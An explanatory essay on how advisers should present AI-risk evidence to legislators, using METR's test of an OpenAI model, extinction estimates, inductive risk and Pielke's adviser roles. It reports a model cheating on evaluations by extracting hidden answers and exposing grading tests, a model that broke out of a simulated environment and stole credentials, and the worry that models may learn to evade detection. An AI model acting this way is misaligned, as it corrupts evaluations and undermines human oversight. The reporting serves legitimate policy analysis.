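METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, summarises a model's abilities as a time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs, and the model may finish much faster, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). To find the 50% horizon, METR estimates how long people need for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

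In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used for grading. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic setup. It then calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

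| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours. Under METR's usual rule, the horizon would have to double almost four times to reach that length, while under the most generous rule this model has already passed it. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

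The right scoring rule depends on what somebody wants to know, so extra care would not reveal a single correct one. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. An official who worries about agents breaking into other people's systems might reasonably count some of it as success, since finding a hidden test takes skills that an attacker could also use.

METR still drew a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It did not believe that the model would allow AI research to run without people. OpenAI supplied the scores, and its legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended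 on non-public information.

An adviser to a Senate committee could put all this into three statements.

| Label | What the adviser may say |
|---|---|
| Finding (report) | METR estimated a horizon of 11.3, about 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating than in any other public model tested the same way. |
| Extrapolation (infer) | The model probably cannot yet do AI research without people. METR infers this from the general trend and from scores that OpenAI supplied, and not from the time-horizon figures. |
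| Value judgement (recommend) | Missing a dangerous model would be worse than delaying a harmless one, so Congress should give outside testers the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. |

The recommendation uses the finding but does not follow from it alone. A senator who thinks delay is the greater danger could accept the first two statements and vote against the third.

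The adviser should not pick one of the three horizons because it suits an argument. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. The comparison is natural, and METR's usual rule is the sensible one for it, but an interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to rank the models with much confidence.

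In its post, METR also said it was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, since a company that catches obvious cheating would probably catch more serious tendencies too. But it added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models had become more honest or that they had become better at hiding it. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

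### Likelihood words

An official who reads that METR does "not believe" something cannot tell whether METR puts the chance at 30% or at 1%. Climate scientists faced the same problem and agreed on a vocabulary for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
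| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap, so authors choose the narrowest one they can defend. They rate confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. They generally attach a likelihood only where the evidence is strong enough to support one.

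Both scales would help with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for its horizon, but it would be wrong to call that range "extremely likely". The interval reflects the limited number of tasks and runs under a single scoring rule, and METR's main doubt is about the scoring rule. "Low confidence" in all three figures would be a better description. A likelihood word would be more useful for METR's inference about automated research, but the adviser should ask METR for its probability rather than choose the word for it.

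Readers can misjudge the probabilities these words stand for. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports expressed. The answers clustered towards the middle of the probability range, so readers typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. The scale also leaves out how bad an outcome would be. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction counts as "unlikely", and a busy legislator may well take that as a reason to give the risk no more attention.

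### Hubinger's estimate

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, researching how to make AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026, he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, included the number but left out the time frame. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, explaining that Anthropic had not adopted the figure and that Hubinger considered the risk from today's models low.

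Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger also wrote in the post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That statement is close to a finding, at least about Anthropic, because the person who leads the work there would know if the company had such a plan. His estimate of more than 10% is an extrapolation, and more exactly a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes something, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. The estimate is not a value judgement, since someone who thought the risk well worth taking could hold the same one, but people often argue about it as if it were.

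To support the number, Hubinger could break it into steps and give a probability for each. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AI far more capable than people within ten years, a 50% chance that its aims would then conflict with human survival, a 60% chance that it could overpower human resistance, and a 60% chance that everyone would die as a result. Multiplied together, these come to about 11%. Somebody who preferred 40%, 30%, 40% and 40% would get about 2%. None of these figures is Hubinger's. A chain like this can miss other routes to the same disaster, but it lets two people find the step they disagree on.

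Researchers can gather evidence on some steps. Progress on tests can help them estimate when very capable systems might arrive, and experiments can help them study what aims such systems might have. Financial Express describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model in an environment where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system. The model later broke out of a simulated test environment and stole credentials. The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would occur in a system that nobody has built. There is much less evidence about the last two steps.

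A forecasting record would also help. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them happen. A committee could not score an extinction forecast in time for the result to matter, but it could ask Hubinger for forecasts on nearer questions, such as next year's test results, and score those.

Agreement from other experts adds less support to a forecast than it may seem to. When the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure, he called it "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. But Hinton had reached a similar number by a similar argument, without any separate body of data. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists and experienced forecasters spent months exchanging arguments about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but still disagreed. The median AI specialist ended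 at about 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record at about 0.4%. Both figures predate today's models, so they don't show that Hubinger is wrong, but they make it hard to call any one number the view of experts.

Prospect complains that the news coverage hardly examined where the estimate came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to think that the true probability is lower. In a briefing, "one alignment researcher's personal probability, with limited evidence and low agreement among experts" would be an accurate label. On the IPCC's scale, "more than 10%" rules out "very unlikely" but includes every higher probability, up to certainty.

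### The paper of 28 September 2026

Three weeks after Coxon's resignation became news, several leading scientists published a warning in which they were far more careful about uncertainty. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

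Chan and colleagues begin with reported figures, such as Anthropic's statement that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 while people supervised only at a high level, up from 1% in March. They call the evidence for an explosion in AI progress preliminary, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold progress back. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, and no data on which tasks those will be. There is also no direct evidence on delays from slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more. They think a shortage of training data would matter more in biology than in computing, where an AI system can quickly test whether a change worked.

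They are most confident about diminishing returns, meaning that each advance tends to take more research than the last. The returns to research effort, *r*, are roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If AI systems did all the research, an *r* of 1.2 would mean that doubling the research made the software about 2.3 times as efficient (2 to the power of 1.2). The same chips could then run about 2.3 times as many automated researchers, so the next doubling would come sooner. If *r* were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

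Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI to estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at those levels, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They make this conditional on AI research being fully automated, *r* staying constant and no other bottleneck appearing. They also note that the data are limited and the models simplified. The five-week figure is therefore an extrapolation that depends on several other extrapolations, and an adviser who quotes it should also quote the conditions.

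Chan and colleagues mark forecasts more carefully in some places than in others. In the abstract, they describe AI as "on track" to do most of the work of AI research within a few years, which sounds like a finding. In the main text, they base a similar claim, that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028, on "some tentative extrapolations". Elsewhere they write that the productivity gains from newer systems are "likely" approaching the level that would set off an explosion. They do not say whether "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, as it does on the IPCC's scale.

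Later accounts of the paper lost some of its caution, though less than one might expect. The web summary of GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* keeps "preliminary" but drops "mixed" and "indirect". Olson's (2026) newspaper article, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, kept more of the caution, reporting that the authors thought an explosion far from certain and listing the obstacles.

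Chan and colleagues make their value judgement near the end of each argument, where they write that the stakes justify urgent attention despite the uncertainty. Their first recommendation depends least on accepting their forecast. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders could use those numbers to estimate *r* and the bottlenecks much better, and someone who doubts that an explosion is coming could support the requirement as a way to show that it isn't.

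### The arithmetic of a rule

Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Write Δ*p* for the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of the disaster. If a government compares only expected costs, the rule pays when

Δ*p* × $1 trillion > $2 billion,

which means that Δ*p* has to exceed 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. A rule that lowered the probability from 1% to 0.7% would be worth its cost, and one that lowered it from 1% to 0.9% would not.

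The reduction equals the probability without the rule, *p*, multiplied by the share of the risk that the rule removes, *e*. If *p* is 10%, the rule needs to remove only a fiftieth of the risk to justify its cost. If *p* is 1%, it needs to remove a fifth. If *p* is 0.1%, even a perfect rule costs more than it saves. Whether the risk is 5% or 10% may therefore matter much less than whether the rule works. Hubinger's estimate is a value for *p*, and even if he were right, a rule that did nothing would waste money.

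Technical knowledge informs some of these terms much better than others. AI researchers can help estimate *p*, though extrapolation is difficult. They can say more about *e* when the rule is technical, for example whether a certain barrier would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But *e* also depends on whether companies comply and whether dangerous work moves elsewhere. Engineers can estimate the hours and computing power a safeguard needs, which is part of the cost. Economists have to add the value of delayed products, and they can also price much of the damage from a disaster, such as lost output after an attack on a power grid.

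Other inputs involve value judgements. If the disaster would happen in ten years and the government discounts future losses at 3% a year, the trillion-dollar loss is worth about $744 billion today, and the threshold rises to 0.27 percentage points. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people think they owe those who will be alive later. A government may also decide not to compare expected costs, and instead pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they insure their houses.

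The arithmetic is much less useful for extinction. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million. At $10 million each, the deaths of 340 million Americans would come to $3,400 trillion, so the benefits of a $2 billion rule would exceed its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million. No experiment can detect a reduction that small, so almost any proposal would pass, including two that contradicted each other. A legislator would still need to ask how a rule would reduce the risk and whether it might increase the risk in some other way.

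### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot just supply the probabilities and leave every value judgement to elected officials, as separating the terms in this way suggests they could. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Rudner's examples, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability of an uncontrolled chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept before they started the first reactor.

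Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How serious that risk is depends on the consequences of each error. Wrongly calling an AI model safe could lead to an attack, and wrongly calling it dangerous could keep a useful product from people who need it. A laboratory that announces "the model is safe" has already decided how much risk of the first error to accept to reduce the risk of the second.

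Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let the people who must act decide whether that is enough. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need different levels of assurance, so a scientist who declared the batch safe could not serve both, but both could use the probability that it is safe. The IPCC's likelihood terms follow much the same idea.

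Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the claim that the evidence supports 90%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey did not think that holding a degree of belief meant accepting a second hypothesis. He may be right, but scientists still have to get their probabilities from data, and someone has to decide what counts as data.

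Heather Douglas examined this earlier stage in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Counting the borderline cases as cancer makes overregulation more likely, and leaving them out makes harmful exposure more likely. Any probability calculated from the counts depends partly on such choices.

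How to treat cheating is a choice of this kind, and METR had to make it before it could report any time horizon. METR handled it well by publishing all three results, which is close to what Jeffrey wanted. It could do this because that choice mattered far more than the others. An evaluation also involves many smaller decisions, such as which tasks to include, how to prompt the model and when to stop a run, and nobody could publish a result for every combination.

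Douglas allows values an indirect role in science, helping to decide how much evidence is enough, but rules out a direct role, in which a scientist accepts a claim because it would be good if people believed it. A tester who fears catastrophe may ask for more runs before calling a model safe, but must not help the case for a slowdown by marking a clean run as a failure. The distinction is clear in principle, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether a tester has respected it. It also leaves open why a tester's fears should count for more than those of the voters who will live with the decision.

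Another philosopher, Gregor Betz, has defended the older ideal of value-free advice by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt them. METR's statement that none of its estimates is robust meets that standard, but it gives a committee very little to act on. An adviser pressed for something more definite will face Rudner's problem again. The practical answer is probably for advisers to state which error they tried harder to avoid, so that a legislator who would have chosen differently can adjust.

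### How much evidence before a rule

Legislators also face inductive risk when they decide how much evidence to require before regulating. Two papers from 2025 are often contrasted on this question. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, argue that AI policy should place a high value on evidence and reflect scientific understanding rather than hype. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

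Casper and his co-authors point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence on AI is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. A legislature that waits for strong evidence will therefore act on familiar, measurable harms first, whether or not they are the worst.

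The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By the mid-1960s, epidemiologists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing findings. Much of the current argument about AI concerns extrapolations, which a scientist can sincerely doubt without having money at stake. The criticism about disclosure is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues, several of whom work for AI companies, also say that much of the data on automated research exists only inside those companies, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post.

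Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to use policy to produce evidence faster, rather than wait until the science is settled. For example, governments could encourage companies to test models before release, make them disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and his co-authors likewise say that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 ways to do so. The two groups would probably support many of the same bills in the next Congress.

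They differ more over what should happen while the evidence is still coming in. Someone who requires strong proof before any restriction is treating unnecessary regulation as a worse error than an unregulated disaster, and someone who would restrict on thin evidence is making the opposite judgement. Public health has a partial answer in GRADE, a system for rating the quality of evidence, and Bommasani notes in his NeurIPS paper that other fields have more mature ways than AI does of deciding which evidence is good enough for policy. But even with a perfect rating system, somebody would still have to decide what rating a ban requires.

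It makes sense for that requirement to rise with the cost of the rule. If a reporting duty cost $20 million instead of $2 billion, it would need to lower the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster by only 0.002 percentage points, a hundredth as much. A legislature can also repeal a reporting duty fairly easily if it proves useless, while a company that has closed a research programme may not be able to restart it. On this view, thin evidence can justify a duty to report, but a long halt to development needs much more evidence.

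The weakness of that approach is that evidence can accumulate for years without anyone acting on it. The approach is also least reassuring for the disasters that worry Hubinger, because conclusive evidence of them would arrive too late. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Someone would then have to specify beforehand which result triggers which measure. If the trigger were a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below or far above it, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

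## Choosing a role and keeping trust

An adviser who has separated findings from forecasts and value judgements still has to decide how many of the three to offer. Someone who tests AI models could publish the results and stop there, answer a committee's questions about them, set out what Congress might do, or campaign for a particular bill. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. names each of these roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He thinks all of them can be legitimate, and objects mainly to scientists who claim one role while playing another.

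### Pielke's four roles

Pielke derives the roles by combining the positions people take in two disagreements. The first is over whether facts come first and policy follows from them, which he calls the linear model, or whether the people who will use research should have some say in it. The second is over what experts owe a democracy. Some think experts should compete for influence like any other interest group, while others want them to help officials understand the options.

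In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, Jasanoff (2008) retells his example of a visitor who wants advice on where to eat. A pure scientist only describes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant, and an honest broker provides information about all of them.

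METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that cheated, shows how much the roles change what a committee hears.

| Role | How the adviser would deliver the result |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it tested the same way. |
| Science arbiter (asked whether the time horizon is reliable) | No. The estimate runs from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the cheating. |
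| Issue advocate | OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. Congress should give outside testers the right to publish. |
| Honest broker | Congress could leave testing to companies, make them report cheating, guarantee outsiders access, or forbid release until a model passes. Leaving it to companies costs least and tells the public least. Forbidding release could delay useful models, and it needs a test that models cannot cheat. |

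The honest broker gives the longest answer, and much of it lies outside a tester's training. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an online summary of his scheme, Pielke admits that one person can rarely act as broker or arbiter on a heated issue, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He thinks committees do both jobs better. He also doubts that pure scientists really exist, since whoever pays for research expects something from it.

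An adviser choosing a role should consider how far people share values and how much uncertainty there is. Pielke (2007), in *Science and decision-making*, argues that science can compel a decision only when people generally agree on the outcome they want and have little doubt about which action will produce it. He imagines about 50 people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so they mostly need to know where and when it will strike, and an arbiter can tell them. If the same people had to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of research would make them agree. In such cases, Pielke leaves the expert a choice between advocacy, which narrows the options, and brokering, which clarifies or adds to them.

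Some AI questions resemble Pielke's tornado example. Hardly anyone wants a model under test to break into another company's servers, and an engineer can say which barriers failed without taking a side. Whether to slow frontier development is closer to his abortion example, because people weigh medical benefits, military advantage and the risk of disaster differently. Human extinction fits neither example well, because nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible but they disagree about whether AI could cause it. Pielke's test favors advocacy or brokering here because the uncertainty is so large, but a legislator would still benefit from an arbiter who reported how widely expert estimates vary.

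Pielke (2007) is harshest about the stealth issue advocate, who campaigns for a policy while claiming only to report the science. An example would be a tester who told Congress, "The science shows that this model must not be released," which presents a value judgement as a scientific finding. Opponents of the policy would then have to attack the science, because the tester has given no other reason for it. In the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke says that issue advocacy often takes this form and threatens to crowd out the other roles.

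### Objections to the scheme

Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, objects that the boundary between tornado and abortion politics moves as knowledge grows. For example, people treated high carbon consumption as a matter of lifestyle until climate science changed that. The same could happen to the dispute over slowing AI if researchers found a reliable sign that a model was about to escape its developer's control. An adviser who had classified the dispute as one about values would then need to reclassify it.

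Jasanoff also denies that widening the options always helps. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research, chaired by Mary Warnock, proposed allowing scientists to experiment on embryos, under state regulation, for up to 14 days after fertilisation. By narrowing the choice to a single limit, the commission gave a bitter argument a workable settlement. AI researchers might likewise do more good by agreeing on one kind of test that nobody may run on a machine with internet access than by giving Congress a longer list of options. Jasanoff would rather have advisers act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives, open about the limits of their information.

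Garrard et al. (2016) argue in *Beyond advocacy* that dividing brokers from advocates relies on too simple an idea of objectivity and ignores the many kinds of engagement in between. A broker has to decide which options to list, and leaving out a ban on superintelligence helps the ban's opponents. Pielke's own career illustrates the difficulty. He accepts that human emissions are changing the climate and has called for a carbon tax, but some climate scientists accuse him of misrepresenting their field and would hardly accept him as a neutral guide to climate policy.

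*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) offers an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, the thoughtful partisan, who openly takes a side but uses expertise to find steps that opponents can also accept. Dotson's example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Companies in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find safer substitutes at a reasonable cost. The scientists don't first have to prove exactly how dangerous each chemical is.

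A researcher who wanted a slowdown could similarly help companies build stronger test environments, which people who oppose a slowdown also want. Dotson concedes that this approach tends to bring gradual change. That is a serious drawback for anyone who, like Hinton, thinks there may be only a year to act.

Another doubt is whether an individual's choice of role matters much. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that governments now have large technical staffs and hear from so many advisers that a single scientist goes unnoticed. That is probably true of most testimony, but Jacob Coxon is an exception. His posts about leaving Anthropic drew more than 100 million views, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026).

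### Bengio's several roles

Yoshua Bengio holds several of these roles at once. The UN scientific panel he co-chairs has a mandate to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so it reports findings relevant to a decision without recommending what to decide. As co-chair, he is a science arbiter, or at most a broker. He is also an issue advocate, who signed the 2023 letter in support of a pause and the October 2026 letter in support of international containment standards.

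On 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) went further in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing research he loved, and he called this motivated reasoning. He acknowledged good reasons to stay at a frontier company, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate in time.

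The letter is also a recruitment appeal. Bengio wrote that LawZero, his non-profit, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and had a plan to secure billions more. He said it lacked time and "people like you".

He also wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is a very strict value judgement. Taken literally, it would rule out any AI project with even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, probably including LawZero's own research. He presumably meant that the present risk is far too high, which more people would accept.

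Whether leaving would help is a separate question. Bengio quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work safe. On that account, staying achieves little. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives some evidence that staying can help. After Coxon left, employees who had stayed at the leading companies urged their executives to pause, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Coxon's departure brought the publicity, but only people still inside could press the executives in person. Bengio doesn't estimate how many departures would slow a company or say who would fill the empty posts.

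Bengio's roles conflict most over evidence that the UN panel has yet to assess. A co-chair helps decide which studies count and how firmly to word a conclusion, and those choices carry inductive risk. He has already written that no company is prepared to build AI safely. If the panel later reports growing evidence that developers are losing control of their systems, an official who opposes regulation can reply that its co-chair had made up his mind beforehand. If the panel reports that the evidence is weak, that finding undermines his appeal for staff and money.

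The panel may also want data from the companies whose researchers he is asking to leave. He does not claim to speak for the UN in his letter, but he describes briefing the Security Council before he makes his request, so his official work lends weight to his campaign.

There is a good case that Bengio can keep the roles apart. He published the letter under his own name in a news publication and told readers about LawZero and its funding, and nobody could mistake the letter for a review of the scientific literature. This is open advocacy, and Pielke accepts that scientists may take different roles over a career as long as they discuss them openly. When he spoke about the panel's work in September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they extrapolate, as an arbiter should.

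The panel also has 40 members, who can object to a draft that repeats one person's opinions. Someone who kept their opinions private would still hold them, and readers would find it harder to allow for them. A rule against taking public positions would exclude a large share of the field's senior scientists, because many have signed at least one public letter since 2023.

This defence is stronger for the panel's reports than for Bengio's own remarks. Colleagues can correct a draft report, but they can't correct his answer before he gives it when a reporter introduces him as a UN co-chair and asks whether companies should stop. He could reduce the problem by always saying in what capacity he is speaking, and by letting another member lead the work on loss of control. Some readers would still doubt him. How many depends on how people react to scientists who take sides, which researchers have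 tested.

### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed over 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the post had six versions, with different levels of advocacy. In some, Wilson described new evidence or the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for action in general, for lower carbon emissions from coal plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

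Kotcher's group published the results in 2017, and one member summarised them in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* in The Conversation. Wilson was about as credible when he called for action or for cuts at coal plants as when he described evidence, and he lost credibility only when he argued for nuclear power. Trust in scientists in general did not noticeably decline in most versions.

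Participants may have reacted as they did to the nuclear statement because they disliked the policy or because they found it an odd thing for a climate scientist to promote. The study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. Beall, Myers and colleagues followed this up in *Controversy matters* with statements about flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Advocacy raised the scientist's credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. Part of the effect depended on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

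A single Facebook post is also a mild form of advocacy, and participants rated every version of it as more scientific than political. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as permission to advocate, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of a much more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In July and August 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults online and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design. He compared the two groups using only the 3,885 participants who favoured either Biden or Donald Trump.

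Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect for one short message, and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Zhang also offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, but only about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement did. Their trust in American scientists in general fell by much less, between 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations.

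*Nature* gained almost nothing from the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly on one measure, and there was little sign that the message changed anyone's view of the candidates. Zhang did not follow participants over time, so the loss of trust may have faded within days. His study also shows how the endorsement can affect people who read about it, but not how it affected the country in 2020.

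Zhang argues that his result and Kotcher's are compatible, because endorsing a candidate is a stronger form of advocacy than endorsing a policy. That is plausible, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Kotcher's used an invented individual, while Zhang's used a famous journal and took place seven years later, after political hostility had grown.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found fairly high trust in scientists in most countries. Across the whole sample, 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public about science, 52% thought they should be more involved in policymaking, and only 23% opposed their advocating for specific policies. These are opinions about scientists in general, and people who approve of advocacy in principle may still think less of a scientist who advocates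 something they dislike.

The experiments suggest that an AI researcher can call for a popular measure without losing much public trust. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a call to slow down is probably more like Wilson's post about coal than his post about nuclear power. Endorsing a candidate would be much riskier, and regularly appearing with politicians from one party might be too. Republican voters could notice that the audience at Hinton and Sanders's briefing was almost entirely Democratic, even if neither man wanted that.

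The comparison with AI is weakest on financial interests. Dr Wilson did not build power stations or own shares in them, while many AI researchers who warn about frontier models work for the companies that make them. None of these studies measured how an audience reacts to that. The studies measured the reactions of ordinary adults, but the UN panel has to convince governments and other scientists. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, a set of interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats a scientist's credibility with colleagues as separate from credibility with the public, because only colleagues can judge whether the work is sound. Bengio could keep the trust of most newspaper readers but lose the trust of researchers who think he has prejudged the evidence.

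### Goldman's tests for rival experts

The listener has a harder task than the adviser. Pielke begins his chapter on decisions with two aircraft on a collision course over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. The pilot of a Russian charter plane received an instruction to climb from the plane's warning system, and almost at the same moment a ground controller told him to dive. The crew followed the controller, the planes collided and 71 people died. Everyone wanted to avoid a collision, but the crew had only seconds to decide which advice to trust.

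A senator who hears Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about AI risk cannot judge their technical claims directly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of indirect evidence that a layperson can use instead: how well the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they hold, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

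Performance in argument is the easiest to observe, because a listener can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections or only repeats a claim. But someone can be good at debate without being right, and Hinton's bus comparison is memorable whether or not 10% is the right number for AI.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Suppose a senator gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and then an expert endorses it. If the expert would do so 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 40% when it is false, the endorsement doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, raising the probability to about 18%. A second, equally reliable expert who worked separately doubles the odds again, raising the probability to about 31%. If the second expert would instead repeat whatever the first one said, the probability stays at about 18%.

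Coxon's supporters fall somewhere between these cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought the public support of people still at Anthropic set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. Their support is some evidence for his view, since they had jobs to lose. However, the Irish Times quotes an employee who wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", which suggests that many of them had formed their opinions together. More than 1,000 employees across the industry had also signed a petition in July for a way to slow development. If a thousand people read the same messages and work on similar models, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

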